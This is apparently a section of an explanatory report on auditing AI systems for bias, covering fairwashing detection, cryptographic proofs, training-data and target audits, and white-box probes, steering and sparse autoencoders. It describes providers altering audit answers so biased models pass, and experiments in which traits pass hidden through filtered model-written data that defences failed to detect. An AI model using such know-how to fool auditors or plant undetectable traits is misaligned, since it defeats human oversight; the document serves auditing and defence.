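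### Comparing with ordinary users' results

Global Witness avoided the problem by buying adverts like any other customer, but regulators often rely on an audit interface that the provider builds for them. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) propose comparing the answers from that interface with what ordinary users see. In a later version of the paper, they note that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections, although the official interface on its own had raised no suspicion.

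The two sources rarely match perfectly. For example, an audit interface might have a field for an applicant's sex, while the public application form has only a name. The auditor could infer sex from the name, but some guesses would be wrong and create mismatches even if the company were honest. The auditor therefore estimates how many mismatches to expect from an honest company and flags the company only if there are significantly more.

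Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this with a simulated income-prediction model whose true impact ratio was 0.24. The altered answers raised the measured ratio to the 0.8 needed to pass, so an auditor who relied on the audit interface alone would have declared the system fair. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons detected the alteration 70% of the time, even though the method of guessing sex from names was only 94.2% accurate. More comparisons improved detection but left fewer queries for measuring the ratio.

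The auditor must estimate the expected number of mismatches from independent data, such as a census. If the provider supplies the estimate, it can overstate the number so that its alterations look like ordinary errors.

This method needs little cooperation, as long as the provider doesn't block the auditor from collecting public results. But it fails if the provider recognises the auditor and treats it differently from other users. A mismatch shows only that the two sources disagree, so the auditor still has to measure whether the system people actually use is fair.

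Several organisations could share the auditing, since a single hospital or employer may have few suitable cases, but some of them might secretly work for the provider. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent over time. In the paper's tests, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the fairness threshold were harder to judge, and the method assumes that the provider can't distinguish the auditors' queries from ordinary ones.

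### Proving fairness without revealing the model

An auditor with the model's weights could run the model independently, but providers often refuse to share them. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider convince an auditor that a statement about a secret model is true, such as "the gap on these 1,000 cases is below 5 points", without revealing anything else about the model.

These proofs require far more computation than running the model. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proved the fairness of a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds, but language models often have billions of weights. The system is fast partly because it calculates fairness from the weights and summary information about the inputs instead of testing the model on a particular set of applicants.

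Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, extend the proof to decisions about real users. Their method relies on *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. The provider gives the auditor a short code computed from the model. The code doesn't reveal the model, but the provider can't later substitute a different model without the code failing to match. The process has three stages:

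1. The provider commits to a model and proves that it is fair on a set of test cases.
2. Users receive decisions as usual. For each decision, the user's device sends the auditor a commitment to the user's data and the answer.
3. The provider proves that the gap across all these decisions is within the limit. The auditor also checks a random sample to make sure that the answers came from the committed model and that the provider hasn't altered the records.

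The second stage adds about a quarter of a second to each decision. An earlier system needed about four minutes per decision for a network with 130 weights. The later audit averages under ten seconds per decision, even for networks with tens of millions of weights.

This is the strongest of the protections against later drift, because it covers the decisions that people actually received. It also requires the most cooperation, since both the provider and the users have to run the software. Users must give truthful information, including their protected attribute, which many organisations can't or don't collect. Franzese and colleagues also assume that the provider doesn't collude with the auditor or users and can't create fake users. Because the auditor checks only a sample, the guarantee covers the vast majority of decisions, not all.

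### Committing to a model before seeing the test

A valid proof can still give false reassurance if the provider saw the test cases before it settled on a model, because what it proves may be true only of those cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography was sound, but the schemes certified behaviour on one dataset, while an auditor wants to know how the model will treat new people.

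One remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases at random. The provider then proves how that model performs on those cases. Since the model is already fixed, the provider can't tailor it to the test.

Luck and colleagues work out the guarantee for a test of accuracy. Suppose the rules allow an error rate of 5%. With 10,000 fresh cases, the auditor can pass any model that errs on up to 7% of them, and the chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above 9% is below one in 1,000. To narrow the margin above the allowed rate from 4 points to 2, the auditor needs 40,000 cases. Luck and colleagues give a similar method for the demographic parity gap.

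The provider has to make the commitment and run the proof, while the auditor has to find thousands of new cases that represent the people the system will serve. Reusing old cases would undermine the guarantee, because the provider may have learned them during the previous audit. The commitment protects users only if someone checks that the committed model is the one making decisions, either by requiring a proof with each decision or, as Franzese and colleagues do, by sampling decisions. An updated model needs a new commitment and a new audit.

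## Examining the training data and development records

Outcome comparisons and paired tests can show that a system treats groups differently, but they rarely show why. To find the cause, an auditor usually needs outside-the-box access, such as access to the documentation showing that the bank used "missed a payment" in place of default. Cen and Alur add that tests from outside can't establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

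### Who is in the data, and how they got there

The first things to check are whether the training data represent the people the system will be used on, and how the provider labelled the data. Rotterdam's welfare department got both wrong with a model it used from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years trying to obtain the system and published its analysis in 2023. The city handed over the code, a list of the model's 315 inputs, internal evaluations and eventually the model itself. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds but sent a web page of charts summarising each input. The page's source code turned out to contain the training records, without names or postcodes.

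People under 27 made up about 7% of welfare recipients, so a representative dataset of that size would have included about 880 of them, but this one had 52. Age was by far the model's most important input, and younger people got higher risk scores based on very few examples.

The labels were also doubtful. The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city found some of these people through random checks, but others through anonymous tips or themed investigations, such as one of all young men on welfare in a particular neighbourhood. Mixing these sources can create a false pattern. Suppose tips uncover a violation 60% of the time and themed investigations 30% of the time, for both men and women. If 80% of the women in the data came from tips and 80% of the men from themed investigations,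 the violation rates will be 54% for women and 36% for men, and the model will rate women as riskier.

To catch this, an auditor needs to know why the city investigated each person. Lighthouse Reports had neither that information nor the labels, so it couldn't compare the model's error rates between groups. If the labels involve judgement, the auditor should also ask two caseworkers to label the same files independently. Frequent disagreement means the model is learning partly from the caseworkers' opinions.

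### Whether the target stands for the right thing

A model can predict its target accurately and still be biased because the target is wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this in commercial software that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically identified the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

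The hospital gave the researchers records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Comparing selection rates would have raised no concern about Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients the software automatically selected, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of white patients.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The software didn't use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and Black and white patients with the same score did go on to have similar costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Black patients were sicker at the same score because they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients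 with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes.

To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%. The figure measures the disparity, but *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models with different targets, the change was smaller. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from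 emergencies and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Each record contributed something different to the finding.

| Record | What the researchers learned from it |
|---|---|
| Risk scores and cutoffs | Who qualified for extra help |
| Self-reported race | Which group each patient belonged to |
| Diagnoses and laboratory results | Black patients were sicker at the same score |
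| Insurance claims | Black patients cost less at the same level of health |
| The software's inputs and target | The software ignored race and predicted cost |
| Enrolment records | Doctors corrected little of the disparity |

The researchers had no contact with the software's maker until they had finished, because the hospital, as a customer, held what they needed. The maker then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Together they tried a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

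The statistics in this study were fairly simple. The harder part was knowing enough about health care to doubt that cost is a good measure of need. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that every audit state who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the target represented the real goal.

### Which features act as proxies

Auditors can look for proxies by going through the list of inputs. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* argues that this would have been enough to identify the biases in Rotterdam's model before the city used it. About 20 of the model's inputs concerned language, which in the Netherlands can indicate ethnic origin. But a proxy may not be obvious from the list. Pymetrics's models, for example, produced adverse impact from gameplay alone. A more thorough check is to train a simple model to guess people's group from the inputs. If it does much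 better than chance, the inputs contain proxies.

The auditor then needs to know how much the proxies affect the results. Lighthouse Reports could test this because it had both the model and the data. It made two copies of the dataset, set everyone's Dutch language skills to poor in one and good in the other, and ran the model on both. People were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged for investigation when their Dutch was listed as poor.

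The same method separates the effect of a feature from the effects of other inputs correlated with it. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. When Lighthouse Reports changed only whether people had a child, the figure was 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other inputs related to parenthood, such as the length of a person's relationship. The method can create implausible people, such as someone over 60 with a young child, so Lighthouse Reports repeated its tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results.

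### What internal tests found, and what happened in live use

An auditor should ask for the provider's own bias tests, and for evidence that anyone ran them. Rotterdam's code included a script that checked whether people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the high-risk group. The city confirmed that it hadn't used the script.

Amsterdam was far more careful when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 inputs, which excluded sex, nationality and age. The city deliberately chose a measure of fairness under which the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group. It also measured the bias of its human caseworkers, which providers rarely do. Lighthouse Reports and its partners obtained the code, documentation and several versions of the model. The city ran their tests on its confidential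 data and sent back totals.

| Stage | Whom the city wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model | People without Dutch nationality, people with non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) and men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Nationality gap mostly gone, but the gap between men and women remained |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

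To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases in which investigators had found a problem counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. The city did the reverse for cases without a problem. This closed the gap between nationalities but widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked.

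Before the pilot, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it selected applications better than staff did. Neither claim proved true in the 2023 pilot on live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at finding real problems, and wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The city cancelled the project that November and went back to caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

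Lighthouse Reports couldn't establish why the bias had reversed. Chance may explain part of it, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 15.0% of men and 18.3% of women, the z-test described earlier would give about 1.8, just short of significance. A shift in the applicants or in the investigators' judgement could also have caused the reversal. Whatever the cause, the city's pre-launch test predicted the pilot's results poorly.

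### How staff use the output

Enrolment records let an auditor check how far human judgement corrects a biased score. Providers often defend such scores by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the doctors' judgement made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health in each band.

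To repeat this check elsewhere, an auditor needs a log of each score, what the staff member saw and what they decided. Many organisations record only the final decision, so an auditor cannot tell whether a disparity came from the model or from the staff.

### Searching the text behind a language model

The training data of a large language model is too large for anyone to read in full. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), one version of OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes its data, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Looking at every document for one second each would take a century. Auditors therefore have to search the text, count things in it or read a sample.

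Searching such a large collection requires an index. A common type, the suffix array, lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. This groups all occurrences of "the nurse said she" together, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list. Even for 4.6 trillion positions, this takes a little over 40 steps. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports that a public index called Infini-gram answers a query in about 30 milliseconds. The paper warns that exact matching misses the same sentence with different punctuation, so counts are minimums. A broken index returns zero, as does a search for an absent phrase, so the auditor should first search for a phrase known to be there. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that also finds similar wording in collections of this size.

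Counts become more informative when the auditor compares them with what chance would produce. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of passages that contain word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. Suppose 1% of passages contain "nurse" and 10% contain "she". If the words were unrelated, 0.1% of passages would contain both. If the actual figure is 0.4%, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is 2. The auditor can then compare this with the PMI for "nurse" and "he".

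Counting can also correct assumptions about training data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that a dataset meant to suit children had a higher rate of toxic and hateful sentences than the text used to train BERT, an older language model.

A random sample is better for judging tone and context, which word counts don't capture. If 3% of 1,000 sampled documents demean some group, the true share is probably between 2% and 4%. But a sample this small will almost certainly miss rare material. Content found in one document in a million would be in 3,200 of OLMo 2's documents, yet a sample of 1,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

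### Why the text is a weak guide to behaviour

The training text influences a model's biases. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and recorded which the model rated as more probable. Models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when the wording of the stereotype had higher pointwise mutual information (PMI) in the training text. PMI measures how much more often words occur together than they would by chance. This relationship appeared early in training and persisted.

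An auditor still can't use the training text to predict how biased a model will be overall. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training data. A model trained on one collection preferred the stereotype in 61.0% of cases and a model trained on another did so in 61.9%, but a model trained on a mixture of the two did so in 63.5%. Removing text from Reddit, a discussion site, brought gender bias closer to neutral on both tests they used, but moved racial bias in opposite directions.

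The study also supports Cen and Alur's point that identical data can produce different models. Ten models that differed only in their random seed had overall scores within 4 percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. Some of that variation may be noise in the test, and the models were small.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) compared a medical language model's predictions with the hospital notes used to train it. The word "refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, yet the model assigned it a lower probability in a sentence about a Black woman than in the same sentence about a white man. Of 32 significant differences between groups in the model's predictions, 21 ran opposite to the word counts.

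The evidence does not establish Soetan's conclusion that the model itself generates most of this bias. A coin tossed 32 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the counts may have no predictive value in either direction. The model had also been trained on general text before it was trained on the hospital notes, and Soetan took patients' race from tables that were not part of those notes.

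A better way to find out how some of the training text affects a model is to change that text and train the model again. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method of this kind, which includes swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mention particular professions. The auditor needs a model whose training they can rerun or continue, and enough computing power to do so.

### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

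Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and this can pass on a trait that no reader would notice in the text. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything other than numbers from its answers and used the rest to train a "student" copy of the same model. The student then became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this experiment.

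*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect with ordinary prose. The teacher model paraphrased text, and the researchers used another language model and keyword filters to remove any sign of the trait. The trait still passed to the student model, even when the text contradicted it.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. In the open models they tested, it depended on the settings of a training method that adds a small set of new weights, and it disappeared when they adjusted all the weights instead. It also depended on the instructions the student model saw. In one experiment, training raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50%, but the share was only 13% when the researchers removed the opening instruction used in training. The effect also appeared in the original experiments on OpenAI's models, whose training method is not public.

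Most of these experiments used a teacher and student based on the same model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites a study by Draganov and colleagues that passed biases between different families of models. None of the defences in that study could reliably detect the biases from the data.

The best-known experiments tested harmless preferences for animals, so it is unclear how often prejudice against a group spreads this way. But the results mean that an auditor can't clear a dataset of machine-written text just by reading it. The auditor should find out which model wrote the text and what instructions it was given, then test both that model and the one trained on its output.

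### What disclosure laws require

California and the European Union now require developers of generative AI, such as chatbots, to publish summaries of their training data. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories of information, while the EU AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" one. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the early disclosures broad and vague. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers.

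The table compares California's categories with what a bias auditor would need.

| Question for a bias audit | What California's summary covers | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| How does the text describe different groups? | Types of data | A searchable index and a random sample |
| Whose writing did the developer filter out? | Cleaning and filtering | The filter rules, and removal rates by dialect and subject |
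| Could another model have passed on a bias? | Whether there is synthetic data | The name of that model and its instructions |
| Why did the developer choose these sources? | How it acquired the data | Records of the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them |

Orr considers the last row the most important, because people can't contest a decision if they don't know why someone made it. More detailed lists of sources wouldn't solve that problem.

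These laws also wouldn't have helped with the hospital or welfare systems described above, since those systems don't generate text. Auditors of those systems have to rely on public records requests, customers' files, contracts or a regulator's powers.

### Providers' objections and secure access

Providers give several reasons for withholding this material, including that it contains trade secrets. The AI company xAI challenged California's law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal such secrets and violate its right to free speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. But a bias auditor doesn't need to publish the secrets, and a confidentiality agreement can protect them, as one did at pymetrics.

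Copyright is a harder problem because developers face lawsuits over the works they used for training, and any detailed disclosure could become evidence against them. An index that returns only counts and short extracts would avoid giving out copies, but it would still help copyright owners find their works in the training data. A regulator could limit who may use the index and for what purpose.

The strongest reason not to send an auditor the files is that they contain personal data. The auditor can instead work with the real data in a secure research room, on a computer controlled by the provider or a trusted third party, and take away only results that have been checked for personal information. Amsterdam's arrangement with Lighthouse Reports was more restrictive, because the journalists never saw individual records. They received totals covering eight demographic characteristics, three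 datasets, and the model before and after reweighting.

This protected applicants but required the journalists to trust the city's figures, which they could check only against its internal reports. An auditor who receives only totals may also miss oddities in the data. In Rotterdam, many people had the code 0 in the language field. They were over-represented in the high-risk group, and the city didn't know what the code meant.

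When the public can't see the data, the auditor can still publish the code and an artificial dataset with similar statistical properties, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Others can then check the method but can't confirm the result.

Access also takes time and money. Cen and Alur argue that auditors often don't need everything involved in a system's development, and that a standard audit can't be tailored to every system. An auditor could first test the system from outside, then request only the records that might explain any gap the tests find.

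Auditors can reproduce a provider's bias tests only if the provider has kept the records. When the city of Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some of the new figures differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Providers should therefore save the exact data, code, random seeds and model behind every bias test they report.

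## Examining the model's internal workings

Outside tests and development records may leave an auditor unsure what inside a model produced a gap between groups, or whether the tests missed one. With white-box access, the auditor can read the model's activations to check whether they carry information about a protected attribute. The auditor can then change the activations to see if the decision changes, which helps show whether the model uses that information.

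### How a concept becomes a direction

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Changing one concept in a text, such as the sex of the person described, often changes the numbers at a given layer in roughly the same way across texts, and researchers call this shared change the concept's direction.

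To find the direction, an auditor collects contrasting texts, such as sentences about women and similar sentences about men, and runs them through the model. The auditor then averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 5) for the sentences about women and (−2, −3) for those about men. The difference is (6, 8). Dividing by its length, 10, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

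The auditor can measure how strongly any text signals gender at that layer. Suppose neutral texts average (1, 1) and a loan application gives (5, 3). The application's position along the direction is (5 − 1) × 0.6 + (3 − 1) × 0.8 = 4, and the positive sign puts it on the feminine side.

The direction's accuracy depends on the texts used to find it. If the sentences about women mention nursing more often than those about men, the direction will mix gender with occupation. The method also assumes that a single direction can capture the concept, which is a crude way to represent gender and an even cruder way to represent race.

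### Present in the model, or used by it

A common way to check whether a model's activations contain information about a person's group is to train a *probe*, a small second model that predicts the group from the activations. If the probe beats chance on new texts, the information is there. This doesn't show that the original model uses the information, a limitation that *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) acknowledges about its own results. If the probe fails, the information may still be there, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated way.

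A model can contain demographic information for legitimate reasons. For example, it must represent a person's sex to choose between "he" and "she" in a reference. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) therefore separates tasks where demographic information is relevant, such as linking names to groups, from tasks where it isn't, such as linking professions to groups.

To show that the model uses the information, the auditor has to change the activations. In *activation patching*, the auditor replaces the activations from one text with those from a matched text and measures how much the output changes. *It's How You Ask* (2026) did this at each of 28 layers with 1,034 pairs of prompts, each pairing language associated with women with language associated with men. Replacing activations in the early layers had the largest effect. However, swapping a layer's activations also carries over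 any other differences between the prompts, so it isolates gender less well than changing a single direction does.

The auditor can also remove the signal. After finding gaps in their hiring tests, Karvonen and Marks moved the activations at every layer of four open models to the midpoint between the groups, along both the race and gender directions. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the signals caused most of the original gaps, especially since the directions came from a separate set of artificial texts. The change also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

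### The steering-vector audit, step by step

Cyberey, Ji and Evans turned these ideas into an audit procedure in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. A steering vector is a concept's direction, scaled so that the auditor can add a measured amount of it. For a bank that uses a language model to judge credit risk, the audit would work as follows:

1. **Define the requirement.** The predicted risk should not depend on the applicant's gender. The auditor decides how much sensitivity is small enough to ignore.
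2. **Prepare the test cases.** The auditor turns applicants' records into text and sets any explicit mention of gender to "unknown".
3. **Extract the vector.** This uses a separate set of texts. Cyberey and colleagues weight each text by how strongly the model itself associates it with one gender, instead of relying on human labels. They then use further texts to choose the best layer.
4. **Neutralise the input.** The auditor removes whatever gender signal the application still carries along the direction.
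5. **Add a measured amount.** The auditor pushes the activations towards one gender and then the other, in steps.
6. **Record the change.** The auditor fits a straight line to the decisions. Its slope is the model's sensitivity, which the auditor compares with the limit from step 1.

Steps 4 and 5 use this formula:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λkv̂, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here h is the model's activations for the application, h₀ is the average for neutral texts, and v̂ is the direction, scaled to length 1. The dot means to multiply matching numbers and add the results, so ρ is the application's position along the direction. The auditor varies λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The scale k converts λ into a distance that is realistic for the model. If the positions of the sample texts run from −5 to 5 while the model's gender scores for them run from −1 to 1, k is 5.

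In the earlier example, h is (5, 3) and ρ is 4. Neutralising gives (5, 3) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, −0.2). Each full unit of λ then adds (3, 4). Suppose the later layers of two models turn the activations (a, b) into a percentage chance of bad credit in different ways:

| λ | Activations (a, b) | First model: 40 + a − 2b | Second model: 40 + 4a − 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−0.4, −4.2) | 48% | 51% |
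| 0 | (2.6, −0.2) | 43% | 51% |
| 1 | (5.6, 3.8) | 38% | 51% |

The first model has a sensitivity of −5 points, so it rates applicants as safer when the auditor makes them more feminine. The second has a sensitivity of zero, but a probe would detect gender equally well in both models.

### What the audit found

Cyberey and colleagues simulated four kinds of decision.

| Task | Decision | Test material |
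|---|---|---|
| Trials | Convict or acquit; life sentence or death | 500 pairs of sentences in African American or mainstream white English, with the defendant's words as the only evidence |
| Credit | Good or bad risk | 1,000 profiles of German bank customers |
| Admissions | Admit or reject | Invented applicants' grades, activities, recommendation letters and first names |
| Diagnosis | One of four answers | Medical exam questions about patients of different sexes and ethnicities |

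The researchers tested three general models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B) on every task. They also tested a specialised model on each of three tasks: Saul-7B for law, Fin-Llama3 for finance and Med-Llama3 for medicine.

In admissions and diagnosis, both the steering method and a standard black-box test mostly found gaps of less than 1 point, which suggests steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The results differed more in the other two tasks. The table shows the effect on predictions of bad credit, in percentage points. A negative figure means the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

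| Model | Black-box, sex stated | Steering, two different vectors | Black-box, strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 and −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 and −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 | +1.1 | −3.7 and −2.2 | −1.8 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, all the figures were between −0.9 and −1.8.

The steering and black-box columns aren't quite in the same units. The steering figure is the change for one unit of λ, but the masculine and feminine ends are two units apart, so it is safer to compare the signs and rough sizes than to say that Llama showed seven times as much bias under steering.

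In the trials, steering towards the Black end of the race direction raised conviction rates in every model, by about 2 percentage points in Qwen, 3 in Llama, 7 in Ministral and 20 in Saul. Conviction rates differed by less than 3 points between defendants who spoke the two dialects.

### How well the result holds up

The names column in the credit table is the best evidence that the internal result reflects something real. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the applicant's stated sex with a first name. A name's position along the gender direction correlated well (0.70 to 0.82) with the share of girls among US babies given that name. With names from the two extremes, Llama's gap was close to the steering result, and Fin-Llama3's had the opposite sign from its original black-box result.

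However, that agreement depends heavily on which names are used. When the test included every name whose bearers are at least 90% one sex, Llama's gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.3. Names given almost exclusively to one sex are probably rarer than average, so they may also signal age or ethnicity.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering changed how the models used the other facts in the application, such as credit history. They calculated each fact's share of the variation in a model's predictions. In Llama, credit history accounted for 33% before steering and 34% during it. Among each model's five most important facts, steering moved no share by more than 1 percentage point, while adding names moved one share by 7 points.

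They also repeated the audit with vectors from a different set of texts. In the trials, both vectors showed the same direction of bias for convictions, although Saul's sensitivity dropped from 20 points to 5. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than white ones, by 6 to 15 points. Two steering vectors can therefore give matching results and still poorly predict what happens when the case file mentions race. The first race vector came from dialect, so it may partly measure how the model responds to a way of writing.

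### Whether an artificial change says anything about real applicants

An auditor can test a loan model by adding numbers to its activations, but the model could be sensitive to a change that no real application would cause. In that case, the sensitivity makes no applicant worse off.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black one, a split consistent with chance.

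Inside the model, the average difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer and nearly vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann then pushed the activations for 32 approved applications with white names towards the Black average. At some middle layers, the strongest push turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Pushing Black applicants' activations towards the white average changed far fewer decisions. The pattern was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, and pushing the activations had no reliable effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

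Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair outputs can hide a bias that matters for decisions. But their strongest push was 40 times the average difference in activations between a Black and a white name. That difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at the layers where they compared the two, so the push was about 40%. Their control, which used pairs of names from the same racial group, flipped far fewer decisions. The differences within those pairs were much smaller, though, so the same multiplier would have given a weaker push. Pushing by the same distance in a random direction would be a more convincing control.

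The same doubt applies to *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026). It found that models' internal estimates of a user's expertise varied more between demographic groups than the reading level of their answers did, and concluded that behavioural tests underestimate the associations inside models. This is true, but the findings are also consistent with models mostly not acting on those associations.

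Still, a hidden sensitivity is a reasonable warning sign, because Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed that equal treatment in one setting may not hold in another. An auditor who finds one should look for realistic inputs that trigger it, as Cyberey and colleagues did with names, and should also measure where real applications lie along the direction and steer only within that range. If no realistic input changes the decision, the internal result doesn't show different treatment.

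### Features that the model has learned

Steering requires the auditor to choose a concept in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* can reveal associations that nobody thought to look for. It is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers work out what each feature means by reading the texts that activate it most.

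Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied this to two of Google's Gemma-2 models, using hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In each model, the researchers found the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. In both models, this feature responded to "African American" but also to mentions of cocaine use. In the smaller model, it also responded to mentions of incarceration and gunshot wounds.

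Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened that feature and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the first model and raised it by 9 in the second. They chose the strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than the size of the increase.

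Switching the feature off also reduced stereotyping in a simple writing task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% of those it invented were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching the feature off reduced it to 46%.

The method did much worse on realistic clinical questions, such as whether a patient's notes showed signs of a particular condition. Changing the stated race shifted the models' answers significantly in all five tests. Yet switching off every race-related feature found with the method, seven in one model and nine in the other, changed the strength of the answers by less than 3%. An auditor who relied on those features would have concluded that race hardly mattered, even though an ordinary paired test showed that it did.

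One explanation is that the models spread information about race over many features and mix it with medical concepts. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found that race was more spread out than gender, which was concentrated in the middle layers, where changing it altered predictions such as a patient's risk of depression. Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for race features with sparse autoencoders and found none, even though steering along the race direction changed decisions. A suspicious feature is therefore a useful lead, but a model may still be biased when the search finds none. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) combines probes, a search for the individual neurons involved and direct intervention, so its results depend less on any one tool.

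### The dispute over how much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur argue that it is the minimum an auditor should have, and that it often strikes a good balance between evidence, cost and confidentiality. But Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, and Casper and colleagues accept that white-box access doesn't guarantee a good audit, so in practice they disagree about what access an auditor should get by default.

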